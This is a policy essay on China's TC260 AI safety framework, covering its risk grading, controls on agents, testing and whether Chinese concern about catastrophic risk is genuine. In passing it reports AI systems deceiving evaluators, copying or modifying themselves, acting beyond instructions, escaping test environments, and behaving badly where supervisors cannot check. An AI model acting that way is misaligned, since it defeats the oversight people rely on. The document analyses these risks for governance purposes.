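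The long appendix on agents covers their whole working life, as the press reported, and OhmyNews compares it to personnel management. An operator gives each agent its own identity and the least access it needs, and a person approves high-risk operations. When the operator retires an agent, it revokes the agent's credentials and ends any remaining processes. These controls restrict an agent's opportunity to do harm, which is the third condition that Bengio and colleagues set out. An agent with no access to a bank's payment system can't empty it, whether a thief is directing the agent or it is acting on its own reasoning. The controls offer less protection against an agent that finds a flaw and gives itself access, or against a model still inside the developer's laboratory, before any customer has set permissions.

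### The grading and its three factors

TC260 introduced the five-level risk grading in 2.0, a year before 3.0, although OhmyNews lists it among the novelties of 3.0. SESEC's account of 2.0 names the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious, and Sheehan and Singer describe the grading as a key update in that version. Version 1.0 proposed only that the state should classify and grade AI systems and match its tests to their level of risk. Version 3.0 keeps the grading but, according to CCTV News, puts more weight on it and on fitting the measures to the grade.

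The grade depends on the nature of the application, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Version 3.0 lists the same three factors but ends with a word meaning "and so on", so a regulator could add others. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects regulators in each sector to adapt the scheme. Ten days after the release of 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal national standard for classification and grading.

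Developers outside China start instead with what a model can do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), for example, defines "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse and for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The company tests how close a model is to each level and applies safeguards accordingly. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a third version that covers more areas of risk, one week after TC260 published version 2.0 of China's framework.

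To see how the schemes differ, suppose a law firm with forty staff summarises contracts using a model that is good enough at breaking into computers to reach the illustrative cyber threshold in METR's template. The model's intelligence is high, but the application is routine and the scale is tiny, so the firm's system would probably be rated low or moderate risk. The firm might have to check the summaries and protect its clients' data.

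If a power company gave the same model control over software in substations that serve millions of homes, the grade would plausibly be major or extremely serious. The model would be no more capable, but the application is critical infrastructure and the scale is enormous. The company could expect outside tests and spot checks, and would need human approval for risky operations and a way to run the grid by hand. These grades are estimates, because it is up to sector regulators to settle the details.

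Before the law firm or the power company signs up, the model exists only on the developer's computers. It has no application and no users, so a regulator cannot measure two of the three factors. Yet at this stage a thief could already copy the model, and it might break out of a test environment. Whoever the customers are, the capability threshold requires the developer to have already protected the model against theft, and to be ready to check customers' identities before selling access to the hacking abilities.

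A capability threshold catches dangerous abilities wherever they are, but when the model is much weaker, the Chinese grading has the advantage because grading by use also catches accidents in important places. If the power company lets an unreliable system with no talent for hacking run its substations, the model is far below the threshold, so no requirements apply. The Chinese grading would still raise the grade because of the application and scale, and it should, since an unreliable system can black out a city.

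Catastrophic misuse is the hardest case for the Chinese grading scheme. A chatbot with a hundred million users would get a high risk grade partly because of its scale, and that grade might bring good safeguards. But if a terrorist downloads an open model and runs it on his own machine, his application has one user, and he won't submit it for grading. The danger comes almost entirely from the model's ability, which is only one of the three factors that determine the grade.

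Version 1.0 comes closest to setting a capability threshold. In it, TC260 recommended that the state register AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as those in specific industries, and require them to have safety protections from design to maintenance. A system could fall under this rule because of its capacities, regardless of its use. But 1.0 gives no figure for the threshold, and crossing it would lead to registration and general protections rather than safeguards against specific dangers.

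### Tests with no failing grade

Nothing in 1.0 requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to stop building one. Under the guidelines, developers should "regularly conduct safety and security evaluation tests", set the goals and scope beforehand, try the model in sandbox simulations, and write detailed reports with proposals for improvement. The guidelines don't define a failing result. A developer could find that a model gives real help with a pathogen, report this with proposals for improvement, and release the model on schedule while still following the testing guidelines, though it would be ignoring the separate advice to remove features that people might abuse.

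One item in the developers' guidelines looks like a check before release. Under it, developers are to evaluate whether a product is ready, based on the legal and risk management requirements of the target market. The strictness of the check would therefore depend on the market, and a company selling where there are no rules on dangerous abilities would face hardly any check.

Most of the other safeguards in 1.0 take effect once a model is in use. Commercial versions should support rollback to an earlier one, and providers should reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse a service and should report incidents promptly to the authorities. The circuit breakers in 2.0 also act on a running system. Such measures suit dangers that emerge gradually or can be reversed. They do little against someone who needs a model's help only once, and providers cannot recall an open-weight model.

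Sheehan and Singer highlight 2.0's recommendation for "establishing an AI safety assessment system". They think that China hopes to manage frontier risks through standards and evaluations without burdensome new regulation, and that its evaluation system for these risks lags behind the American one. Jiang quotes Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote commentaries on 2.0. Hong thinks that it aligns China's measures with international practice, and his examples are labeling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. China does agree with the United States and the European Union on both, but labels do not stop a model from helping someone make a weapon.

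Officials describe more ambitious testing for 3.0. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV News that the content, range and scenarios of the tests will change with the technology, and that stage-by-stage assessments and emergency tests will run through the whole process. Together with checks by third parties and regulators, this would give outsiders a larger role than some Western companies have accepted. Neither Li nor Wen Yuheng, in the excerpts from his China Central Television interview that China Daily published, mentioned a test result that would keep a model off the market or halt its development. Wen said that safety measures should match the level of the specific risks that people identify as they innovate. This follows the logic of an if-then commitment but does not specify the risk thresholds or the measures they would trigger.

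Some measures in 3.0 make trials easier. OhmyNews describes regulatory sandboxes with entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which participants are exempt from liability. This leniency is reasonable for a delivery robot, whose failures are small and teach the developer something. It would be dangerous in a trial that could cause an engineered outbreak, so it matters a great deal which trials the entry criteria exclude.

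The framework lacks a stopping rule, but METR found that the policies of several developers outside China lack one too. A guidance document also doesn't need such a rule if binding regulations contain one.

### How far each version gets

The table scores the three versions on the first four levels of convergence. The fifth, practice, depends on what developers do, so it can't be judged from the texts.

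| Level | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Partly. "Loss of control" also means a failed self-driving car | Partly. It also means the spread of weapons knowledge | Mostly. Uses "catastrophic risk" and discusses alignment and hidden abilities |
| Shared list of risks | Yes. Weapons, cyberattacks, runaway AI | Yes | Yes |
| Shared account of the harm | Misuse: yes, in one clause. Loss of control: barely | Misuse: partly, with the stress on leaked knowledge. Loss of control: partly, with sudden leaps | Cyberattacks and loss of control: mostly, with reported cases |
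| Shared method | Little. Regular tests, and registration above an unstated threshold | Little. Five grades that depend heavily on use | Little. The same factors, with layered checks and controls on agents |

The framework's first version already contained the complete list of risks, so China's recognition of catastrophic risk goes back about two years. The account of loss of control changed most, from one sentence about self-aware machines to a description of how present systems misbehave.

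Some of these scores are open to argument. On misuse, someone who values detail could rank 2.0 above 1.0, because 2.0 explains where a model's weapons knowledge comes from and who might want it. 2.0 scores lower because of what that explanation would lead a regulator to measure. The score for method in 3.0 could also be higher, since rules that limit what agents may do belong in any serious plan for keeping AI under control. It is lower because those rules don't depend on what a model can do, and tying rules to capabilities is the defining feature of the international method.

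TC260 could improve the bottom row without changing the framework. The formal grading standard still needs a method for determining a system's level of intelligence. If that method tests for specific dangerous abilities, and the standard attaches duties to the highest results regardless of the application or number of users, China would in effect have a capability threshold.

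## The case that the concern about catastrophic risk is genuine

The wording of the framework can't settle whether the people who shaped it really fear the disasters it names. The case that some of them do has four premises:

- TC260 described the dangers more specifically in each version, as people who were following them would.
- The drafters include people who work on these risks.
- Experts in China hold the concern for their own reasons, whatever diplomatic use it may have.
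- The Communist Party has its own reason to fear systems that escape human control.

Together, these four points describe a plausible way that real worry could have entered an official text. Experts who believe in the danger had a chance to write about it, and the leadership had no reason to remove it. Someone could still accept all four points and think that the passages are mainly for foreign readers.

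### Who holds the view

Few analysts argue without qualification that the concern is genuine, and they disagree about the framework's first version. Concordia AI's 2024 newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* found "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in 1.0, but added that the technical measures "largely lack provisions" aimed at them. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called the same document "super high level and very light" on AI safety in a May 2026 ChinaTalk conversation, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* They were probably judging different things. Concordia looked at which risks were listed, and the list was striking for a Chinese standards body. Sheehan was comparing 1.0 with its successor, and 1.0 has only one sentence on runaway AI.

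Sheehan and Singer see version 2.0 of the Framework as an attempt to think ahead about large-scale dangers, and conclude that Beijing "may be giving real weight to what has been predominantly symbolic rhetoric". They think the concern is real enough to produce technical work, but that China still weighs development more heavily than risk, in rhetoric and in practice. They also expect control of political content to remain the main driver of binding rules.

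Concordia AI led its brief of 23 September 2026 with version 3.0 of the framework, under the title "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump" (*AI Safety in China* archive). The title presents the framework as a clue to Beijing's thinking before the summit. Two weeks earlier, Concordia had reported that the regulator was flagging loss of control and the risks of AI in biology.

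*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that China has signalled willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, published the memo. It lists twelve items, from a speech by Xi Jinping to remarks by individual scholars, and doesn't discuss TC260's framework. All seven official items come from international conferences, dealings with foreign governments or the foreign ministry. A state with purely diplomatic motives would also talk about AI risk in those settings, so the official items reveal little about motive and the scholars' statements are more useful.

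Each of these observers has a stake in the answer. Concordia is a social enterprise that exists to promote AI safety, partly by connecting Chinese and foreign experts. It would have less to do if foreigners decided that China didn't care, and it has reason to be tactful because it works in Beijing. Singer convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, and MIRI's proposals need China's cooperation. However, Concordia also publishes much of the evidence against the optimistic view, including several of the findings below. Selection is the more likely distortion, because a newsletter about AI safety in China makes the subject look more prominent than it does to a Chinese official who deals with it occasionally.

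### More detail each year

The framework has become more detailed, at least on loss of control, but this is weak evidence of concern. A committee that revises a list every year will add detail whether or not it is concerned, and by 2026 there were plenty of incidents in the industry to summarise.

Some of the additions in 3.0 are harder to explain as routine. TC260 casts doubt on safety tests, the tool Chinese regulators rely on most, and criticises the open-weight models that Chinese companies promote. Drafters who were writing only as a formality could have left out both points. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, also points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that the framework now asks developers to validate safety during training, well before a product reaches users.

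But progress looks less steady if the account starts a few months earlier. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia describes the sequence in a talk, *AI Policy in China*. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document on safety assessments for generative AI services. It suggested that providers pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and misuse for cyberattacks or for biological or chemical weapons. TC260 then began turning the document into a national standard. The first draft, in May, omitted those risks, but the first version of the framework included them in September.

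So the risks were dropped as the text gained authority and returned in a non-binding document. Later documents fit this pattern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported that the final versions of China's first national AI security standards concentrated on current harms, and its *AI Safety in China #23* noted that TC260's emergency-response guideline, issued a week after version 2.0, didn't explicitly address frontier risks. One explanation is that the concern is too weak to justify burdening anyone. Another is that a standard needs measurable requirements, and in 2024 there was no agreed test for whether a model deceives people. Ng noted the lack of concrete testing requirements. Both are probably partly right.

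Some of the new wording also came from the Party leadership. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, held a study session on AI and called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Xi used almost the same series in his July 2026 speech, and it reappears in the fifth principle of 3.0, on keeping AI under human control. Its inclusion there shows what the leadership has endorsed, but is weak evidence of what the drafters believe, because they could hardly have left it out.

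### Two professors and two emphases

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the discussion of extreme risk among the most important updates in 2.0. In a Chinese-language commentary that Sheehan and Singer translate, he writes that the new version brought existential risks "into policy considerations", giving weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour as examples. He was writing for Chinese readers, which is slight evidence against the idea that these passages matter only abroad. He also treats the subject as new, although 1.0 had already listed both dangers. The earlier entries apparently made little impression on him, which supports Sheehan's low opinion of that version.

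Wen Yuheng gave a very different account of 3.0. In the interview excerpts that China Daily published, he describes the "structural shift" as the attention to agents and robots. He says nothing there about weapons or human extinction, though 3.0 mentions catastrophic risk by name.

I think it would be a mistake to conclude from this that interest in extreme risk faded within a year, or at least the evidence is too weak to show it. An interviewer who asks what is new will hear about agents, because extreme risk was no longer new in 2026. An agent that acts beyond its instructions is also a small, present-day form of loss of control, so the two men's subjects overlap.

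The difference matters more for enforcement. If Wen's summary is a fair guide to how regulators will measure companies against 3.0, they will check agents' permissions and robots' safety, because they can already check those. Hong's phrase describes an earlier stage, when officials can begin to discuss a danger.

### What is known about the drafters

Sheehan and Singer say that version 2.0 of the framework brought together many of China's leading experts on AI policy, evaluation and technical standards. This doesn't establish expertise in catastrophic risk, since most evaluation in China concerns content and data. But Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, name three institutions that do both kinds of work: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry; the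 Shanghai AI Laboratory; and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests range from checking for outputs that might harm China's image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

Sheehan offers more direct evidence than a list of participating organisations, which can't show who wrote the entry on pathogens or whether anyone argued about it. In September 2025 he asked some people involved with 2.0 what its safety passages reflected about Chinese policymaking. He recounts in ChinaTalk that they said the subject was on the agenda and they were thinking about it, but didn't yet know what they thought. The account is second-hand, its sources are anonymous, and Sheehan is exactly the kind of foreigner a diplomatic text would be meant to impress. But someone trying to impress him would presumably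 have claimed more conviction. I'd treat the account as the best available evidence of the bureaucracy's thinking at that time, and it suggests the bureaucracy was interested but undecided.

Since then Zhou Bowen, who holds firmer views, has gained a formal role as head of a working group on technical standards for AI safety and security, which the authorities set up early in 2026. Zhou had helped steer the Singapore research agenda, and he heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Sheehan regards as one of China's more safety-minded organisations. His appointment is better evidence of genuine concern than an acknowledgements page, because somebody with authority had to choose him.

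### Scholars who worried before it was useful

The premise about independent experts is the best supported of the four. Singer and colleagues trace the concern among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s. In 2021 the science ministry published ethical norms calling for AI to be "always under human control". Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, chaired the advisory body that produced them. The norms came two years before Britain held the first AI safety summit and China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, so there was a much smaller audience to impress.

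Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. His signature is hard to explain as service to Beijing's diplomacy. When American AI executives renewed calls for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

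Chinese researchers also do technical safety work, which diplomats rarely read. They built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers help with weapons and cyberattacks as well as psychological manipulation. In 2024 a team from Renmin University and WeChat AI studied whether a stronger model trained under a weaker one's supervision would behave well in areas the supervisor understands and badly in areas it doesn't. The team found that this happens when some of the training goals conflict.

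It is less clear how far the concern extends beyond such people. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that artificial general intelligence could escape control, but ranks this as a medium-to-low governance priority because it considers this unlikely soon. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Chinese discussion was still mostly about chip restrictions, model filing, content compliance and copyright, even after Anthropic's Mythos showed what a model could do in cyberattacks. More recently, Tsinghua CISS has pointed to Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, who now discuss general intelligence and safety evaluation in public.

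Foreign readers are likely to overestimate how many Chinese experts are concerned about catastrophic risk, because they keep seeing the same few names. Yao, Xue and Zeng appear in the joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists, in Carnegie's research and in MIRI's memo, and all three are at ease in international meetings. Singer and colleagues describe the position these three hold as a minority one in Chinese AI policy.

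The scholars' motives are also not always easy to separate from the state's. In May 2026 Concordia AI summarised a piece by Chinese authors who warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. They also argued that only China and the United States could lead the world to a solution. Their fear may well be sincere, but their proposal also gives China a leading role.

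### How the experts gained a platform

The scholars' main institutional success is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues reconstruct its history from dozens of interviews. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and some of the Chinese experts following these events wanted China to have one. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic.

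In July the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for an AI safety supervision system. Ng considers this one of the strongest public signs of concern among top leaders. However, the official explanation of the decision mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", none of which is a catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues note that a senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in *People's Daily* in favour of research on "frontier safety technology". Supporters of the scholars could cite the decision to back their case even if Party leaders did not mean quite the same thing by it.

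Over the following months, Beijing and Shanghai set up rival institutes, and websites appeared for a supposed Chinese national institute. In February 2025 the experts launched CnAISDA at a side event of the Paris AI summit, though MIRI dates its founding to June 2025. They made it a network of existing institutions so the government didn't have to choose between the rivals. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a centre at Tsinghua, became its public advocate and said that it had government support.

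When Singer and colleagues studied CnAISDA, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. CnAISDA showed few signs of testing models itself, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

The launch document has a similar discrepancy between its English and Chinese versions. In the English version, the signatories want to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version refers to giving early warning about such systems but has no word for "threshold". This may just be a loose translation, but it bears directly on convergence because thresholds are central to the international method, and a Chinese official who read only the Chinese text wouldn't have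 found them there.

Singer and colleagues conclude that the experts' concern is authentic, but that the government probably backed them mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions. This distinction is also useful for the framework, because one group can create an institution out of fear and another can allow it out of ambition.

### Whether the experts changed anything

When version 2.0 of the framework came out, Geopolitechs objected that academics were debating AI governance intensely while the government had grown cautious, and that many of the academics' discussions seemed to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". Singer and colleagues took a largely similar view in mid-2025, when CnAISDA had not produced substantial domestic policy and, in particular, had produced no rigorous safety evaluations of China's most advanced models.

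Concordia AI describes a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed at a meeting in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. It called for national authorities that could detect and respond to catastrophic AI risks, and for developers to show those authorities that their systems weren't crossing red lines. The signatories included people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The next day, TC260 published version 1.0 of the framework, which listed the risks but included neither proposal. The text would already have been finished by then, but the scientists' ideas predated the meeting.

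The objection is weaker against the framework than against policy in general. Geopolitechs, in explaining why the CAC had been slow to issue new binding laws, interpreted TC260's annual updates as the regulator's way of keeping its influence in the meantime. Experts are more likely to get their way in a non-binding document like this, because a ministry that wants faster growth loses nothing by accepting a paragraph about catastrophic risk. The experts' fears could therefore be the real source of the catastrophic passages even if the experts have hardly any influence on the law, in which case the passages would be of little help in predicting Chinese regulation.

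### The Party's own reason

According to Sheehan and Singer, one of the Party's fears is that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". The Party could have this fear without altruism or foreign influence, because it doesn't tolerate independent centres of power and would be unlikely to tolerate an AI system it couldn't control. Julian Gewirtz, who directed China policy at the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk that he can think of no regime more inclined to plan for worst cases than the Party under Xi.

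This gives China's leaders a reason to be afraid if the danger is real, but it doesn't show that they think it is, and a worst-case planner can focus on other threats. Sheehan replied that the Party's paranoia is mostly about the United States. After Mythos appeared, he heard conflicting reports from people who deal with different parts of the bureaucracy. Some officials treated it as the kind of cybersecurity problem they had handled for years, while others seemed badly shaken.

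Sheehan also said that people in China have long been more sceptical than Americans that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons. He suggested that this is because China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists, though he called the idea "half-baked". Gewirtz and the host, Jordan Schneider, did not dispute the scepticism but thought his explanation was wrong. Gewirtz instead thought that Chinese officials have assumed AI adds little to what attackers can already do, an assumption that may now be changing.

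The Framework's account of loss of control improved with every version, while the risk of a novice using AI to make a pathogen, clearly visible in 1.0, had become less prominent by 2.0. One would expect this pattern if the Party's instincts shaped the text. But the incidents of 2026, in which models broke out of tests, would have pushed any drafter in the same direction, so the pattern is only modest support for that explanation.

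### Concern without slowing down

The principles in version 3.0 begin by naming the promotion of AI innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务). They also describe preventing risk as the starting point and the end goal, which sounds more important, but they don't specify which takes precedence when the two conflict. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace their progress, China Daily described this as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

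Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, thinks that China takes AI risk seriously and rejects only the premise that its own progress is the problem. Her view seems logically sound to me, because a government that trails in a race has good reason to distrust the leading company's proposal to slow down, however much it fears the technology. President Trump also rejected the proposal. Still, a concern that never outweighs development would be hard to distinguish from no concern until something forced a choice between safety and development.

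Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about releasing open-weight models. Based on Beijing's conduct during COVID-19, she expects it would then close itself off rather than share what had happened.

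## The case that the framework is diplomatic positioning

The diplomatic reading is roughly that TC260 wrote about weapons and runaway AI so that China could answer foreign accusations of recklessness without slowing its AI developers or causing its companies any losses. China would also gain a larger say in global AI rules and a good reputation in the countries it hopes will adopt its models.

The claim of diplomatic positioning can apply to the whole framework or only to its passages on catastrophic risk. A committee could write a long manual for Chinese companies and still add a few paragraphs at the request of diplomats, so proof that the manual is for domestic readers would be very weak evidence about the purpose of those paragraphs.

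### Signs of a foreign audience

TC260 gave version 1.0 an international purpose by saying it would help carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal to other governments. But Chinese agencies routinely present their work as carrying out something the leadership has announced, so a committee with no interest in foreign audiences would have gained just as much by mentioning the initiative.

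The official English text is better evidence, because a translation is meant for foreign readers. But foreign companies that sell AI in China need to know what Chinese regulators recommend, so TC260 may not have had diplomats in mind. The safety association CnAISDA has an English-only website, which is a clearer case of writing for foreigners.

The most outward-looking wording is in the principles of 3.0, where TC260 uses the term "catastrophic risk" in a call for research into shared international guidelines. The term comes from the foreign debate, so its use in a passage about international cooperation fits the diplomatic reading well. But drafters worried about such risks might have put it in the same place, because an engineered pandemic or an escaped AI system wouldn't stop at China's border.

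### Carnegie's objection

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for readers in China. They point out that TC260, a committee with a record of producing domestic standards, released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations.

Both points have some force. China has plenty of venues for reaching foreigners, and Chinese officials and experts use them. Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the experts behind CnAISDA launched it alongside a summit in Paris. Cybersecurity Week would be an odd place to release a document meant mainly to impress other governments. Ten days after releasing 2.0, TC260 also invited organisations to help turn the framework's risk grading into a national standard, which is slow, technical work that few foreigners will notice.

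The lack of capability thresholds strengthens the objection. Chinese experts do include them when writing for international colleagues, as in the World Internet Conference paper that Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led and the English version of CnAISDA's launch document. Because the framework is non-binding, TC260 could have added a similar sentence without creating any obligation, and safety researchers abroad would have quoted it. In three versions, TC260 never tied a dangerous capability to a stated threshold, which suggests that the drafters weren't writing for those researchers.

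Still, Sheehan and Singer's points are about the document as a whole, and a diplomat could have influenced parts of it. If anyone added material to 3.0 for foreign readers, it is more likely to be in the opening principles, which a diplomat would read first and a compliance officer could skip. The lines on human survival and international guidelines are there, while the entry on models that deceive their evaluators is in the list of technical flaws that developers are supposed to find and repair.

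### The September calendar

The timing of version 3.0 is weak evidence of diplomatic positioning. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026, nine days before Xi arrived in the United States for his summit with Trump. But TC260 had also released 1.0 and 2.0 during September's Cybersecurity Week, so the date was predictable from those releases alone.

A mid-September release was almost certain whether or not diplomats had a hand in the framework, so the ratio used to define diagnostic evidence is close to one. Coincidences of this kind are also easy to find. World leaders gather at the UN General Assembly every late September, so every version of the framework has come out shortly before a major diplomatic occasion.

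The timing would have suggested diplomatic positioning if TC260 had broken its pattern, for example by bringing the release forward to come before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, or if Xi's delegation had used the framework in Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a short report on what the two sides agreed, doesn't mention the framework.

Even with a fixed date, officials who knew that a summit was coming could have asked for late changes to the text, such as a friendlier sentence about international cooperation. But they could hardly have produced the nine-page appendix on agents that way. Wen Yuheng attributes the focus on agents to the spread of such systems from the end of 2025, a reason unrelated to the summit.

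### The Foreign Ministry's answer

The day after Chinese authorities released 3.0, reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about warnings from the American AI industry. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI. He said that "no single country or enterprise" could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should play the main role. He then mentioned the release of 3.0.

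This is the best-documented diplomatic use of the framework. Trump had just dismissed the same warnings as a "scam", so China could look like the responsible power without giving anything up. But a spokesperson will cite any useful document his government published the previous day, whatever the reasons for writing it, so a ministry's use of the framework is weak evidence about why TC260 wrote it.

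Guo's failure to mention 3.0's principle on threats to human survival may be more informative. The question was about human extinction, but in PTI's account he described 3.0 as an update to the classification of AI risks, with recommendations on technical safeguards and governance. If TC260 had written the principle for diplomats to quote, this was an excellent occasion to quote it. One press conference answer doesn't prove much, but it is more consistent with the ministry finding the framework useful than with the ministry having ordered the passages.

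Guo also said that China takes the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously. Xi had used the same pair of terms (内生和衍生风险) in Shanghai two months earlier, and TC260 had used them before either man. "Inherent" risks were one of the two groups in 1.0, and the word translated here as "secondary" is TC260's term for the "derivative" risks it added in 2.0. The terms may have passed from a technical committee to the leader and then to the diplomats, the opposite of what one would expect if diplomats had supplied them. All three could also have drawn on some earlier Party text.

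### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi's address to the World AI Conference in July 2026 was openly diplomatic, unlike the framework. It was his first in-person speech at the conference, which China used to promote a new World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, presents five specialists' views on what the speech meant. None of them mentions TC260's framework, so their views are evidence about the leadership's motives and only indirectly about the drafters'.

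Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, noticed that Xi referred explicitly to "loss of control" (失控). As far as she knows, it was the first time he had applied the phrase specifically to AI, although he had raised the danger for future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it. Chinese policymakers have long called for AI to be "controllable" (可控), which can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, treated human control as a matter of preserving human judgement and power.

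Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group comes closest to the diplomatic reading. She writes that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models, the general-purpose systems that others build on, as a distant and low priority. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share international concerns, particularly in markets where they want people to adopt Chinese AI. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

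The same progress could just as easily have made the leaders genuinely worried, because a country whose own models can break into computers has more to fear from them. Lu's explanation, that Beijing took up catastrophic risk because its models had become good enough for world leadership, also fits Xi better than TC260. The committee's framework listed weapons and runaway AI as risks in September 2024, several months before DeepSeek's R1 model convinced many foreigners that Chinese AI had nearly caught up.

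Lu and Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, describe different foreign audiences. Lu writes about leaders who share the worries of the 200 or so researchers and former heads of state who signed a call for AI "red lines". Costigan writes that policymakers in Washington "are not the target audience" for much of what China said in Shanghai. Her examples are Xi's line on the diversity of civilisations and a section on "respecting diverse governance models" in a new CAC initiative on AI agents. Both would appeal to countries that have no leading AI laboratory and fear exclusion from the AI economy.

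Kendra Schaefer of Trivium similarly sees the new organisation as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of drawing developing countries towards Chinese AI, though she won't believe it is gaining traction until more countries join.

If Costigan and Schaefer are right about the audience, the diplomatic reading explains the passages that matter here less well. Countries that fear being shut out of AI want access, training and cheap models. A warning about AI seizing power does little for them, and might even suggest that the open models on offer are dangerous. China's commitment to open-source technology is much easier to explain as an appeal to these countries.

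The speech also had a domestic audience. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America who attended the conference, describes officials and academics using careful language on stage to signal guidance that companies will interpret and may benefit from following. A speech at an international conference can therefore serve as an instruction to Chinese firms, and a committee document at a domestic event can also reassure foreigners.

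### The refusal to slow down

On 12 September 2026, two days before TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to pace frontier development. Trump's administration rejected the idea, partly because China wasn't slowing down. Beijing rejected it too. On the Trivium China Podcast, Schaefer lists the China Daily attack, a diplomatic statement against a coordinated slowdown, and an article in the state-run Global Times that questioned Amodei's motives. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published an essay that discussed some existential risks and indirectly accused American laboratories of hypocrisy.

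This seems at first to count against the diplomatic reading. A government that only wanted credit for caring about AI safety could have welcomed the proposal warmly, but Beijing did not. A warm welcome would have pleased the people most worried about catastrophe and made Washington look isolated. It would also have carried little risk, because Trump had already refused, so nobody would have asked China to act on it.

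However, Amodei had also warned that Chinese dominance in AI could threaten national security, so praising his essay would have meant praising an argument for keeping China behind. A pause led by a few rich countries would also be unpopular with the developing countries that Costigan describes. Beijing's refusal counts against the idea that it tries to please Western safety advocates, but not against the idea that it wants to lead a different group of countries.

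Schaefer argues that the hostile response hides how much regulation Beijing is already planning, and that Beijing rejects only the premise that its own progress is the problem. Open-weight models are part of the reason. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, now build on Chinese ones, and a slowdown would threaten the influence this gives China abroad.

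A government could use Schaefer's argument to excuse almost anything. Every laboratory and state in the race would prefer to blame someone else, and OpenAI and Anthropic could say much the same about each other. But her argument can be tested because she attached a forecast to it. Writing about Xi's speech in July, she expected tighter regulation at home, most likely more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. Those rules would slow Chinese developers and cost them money. If they appear, they will support her account of a state that fears the technology but rejects American terms, and if they don't, the more cynical explanation of the hostile response will be more plausible.

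### What the sceptics doubt

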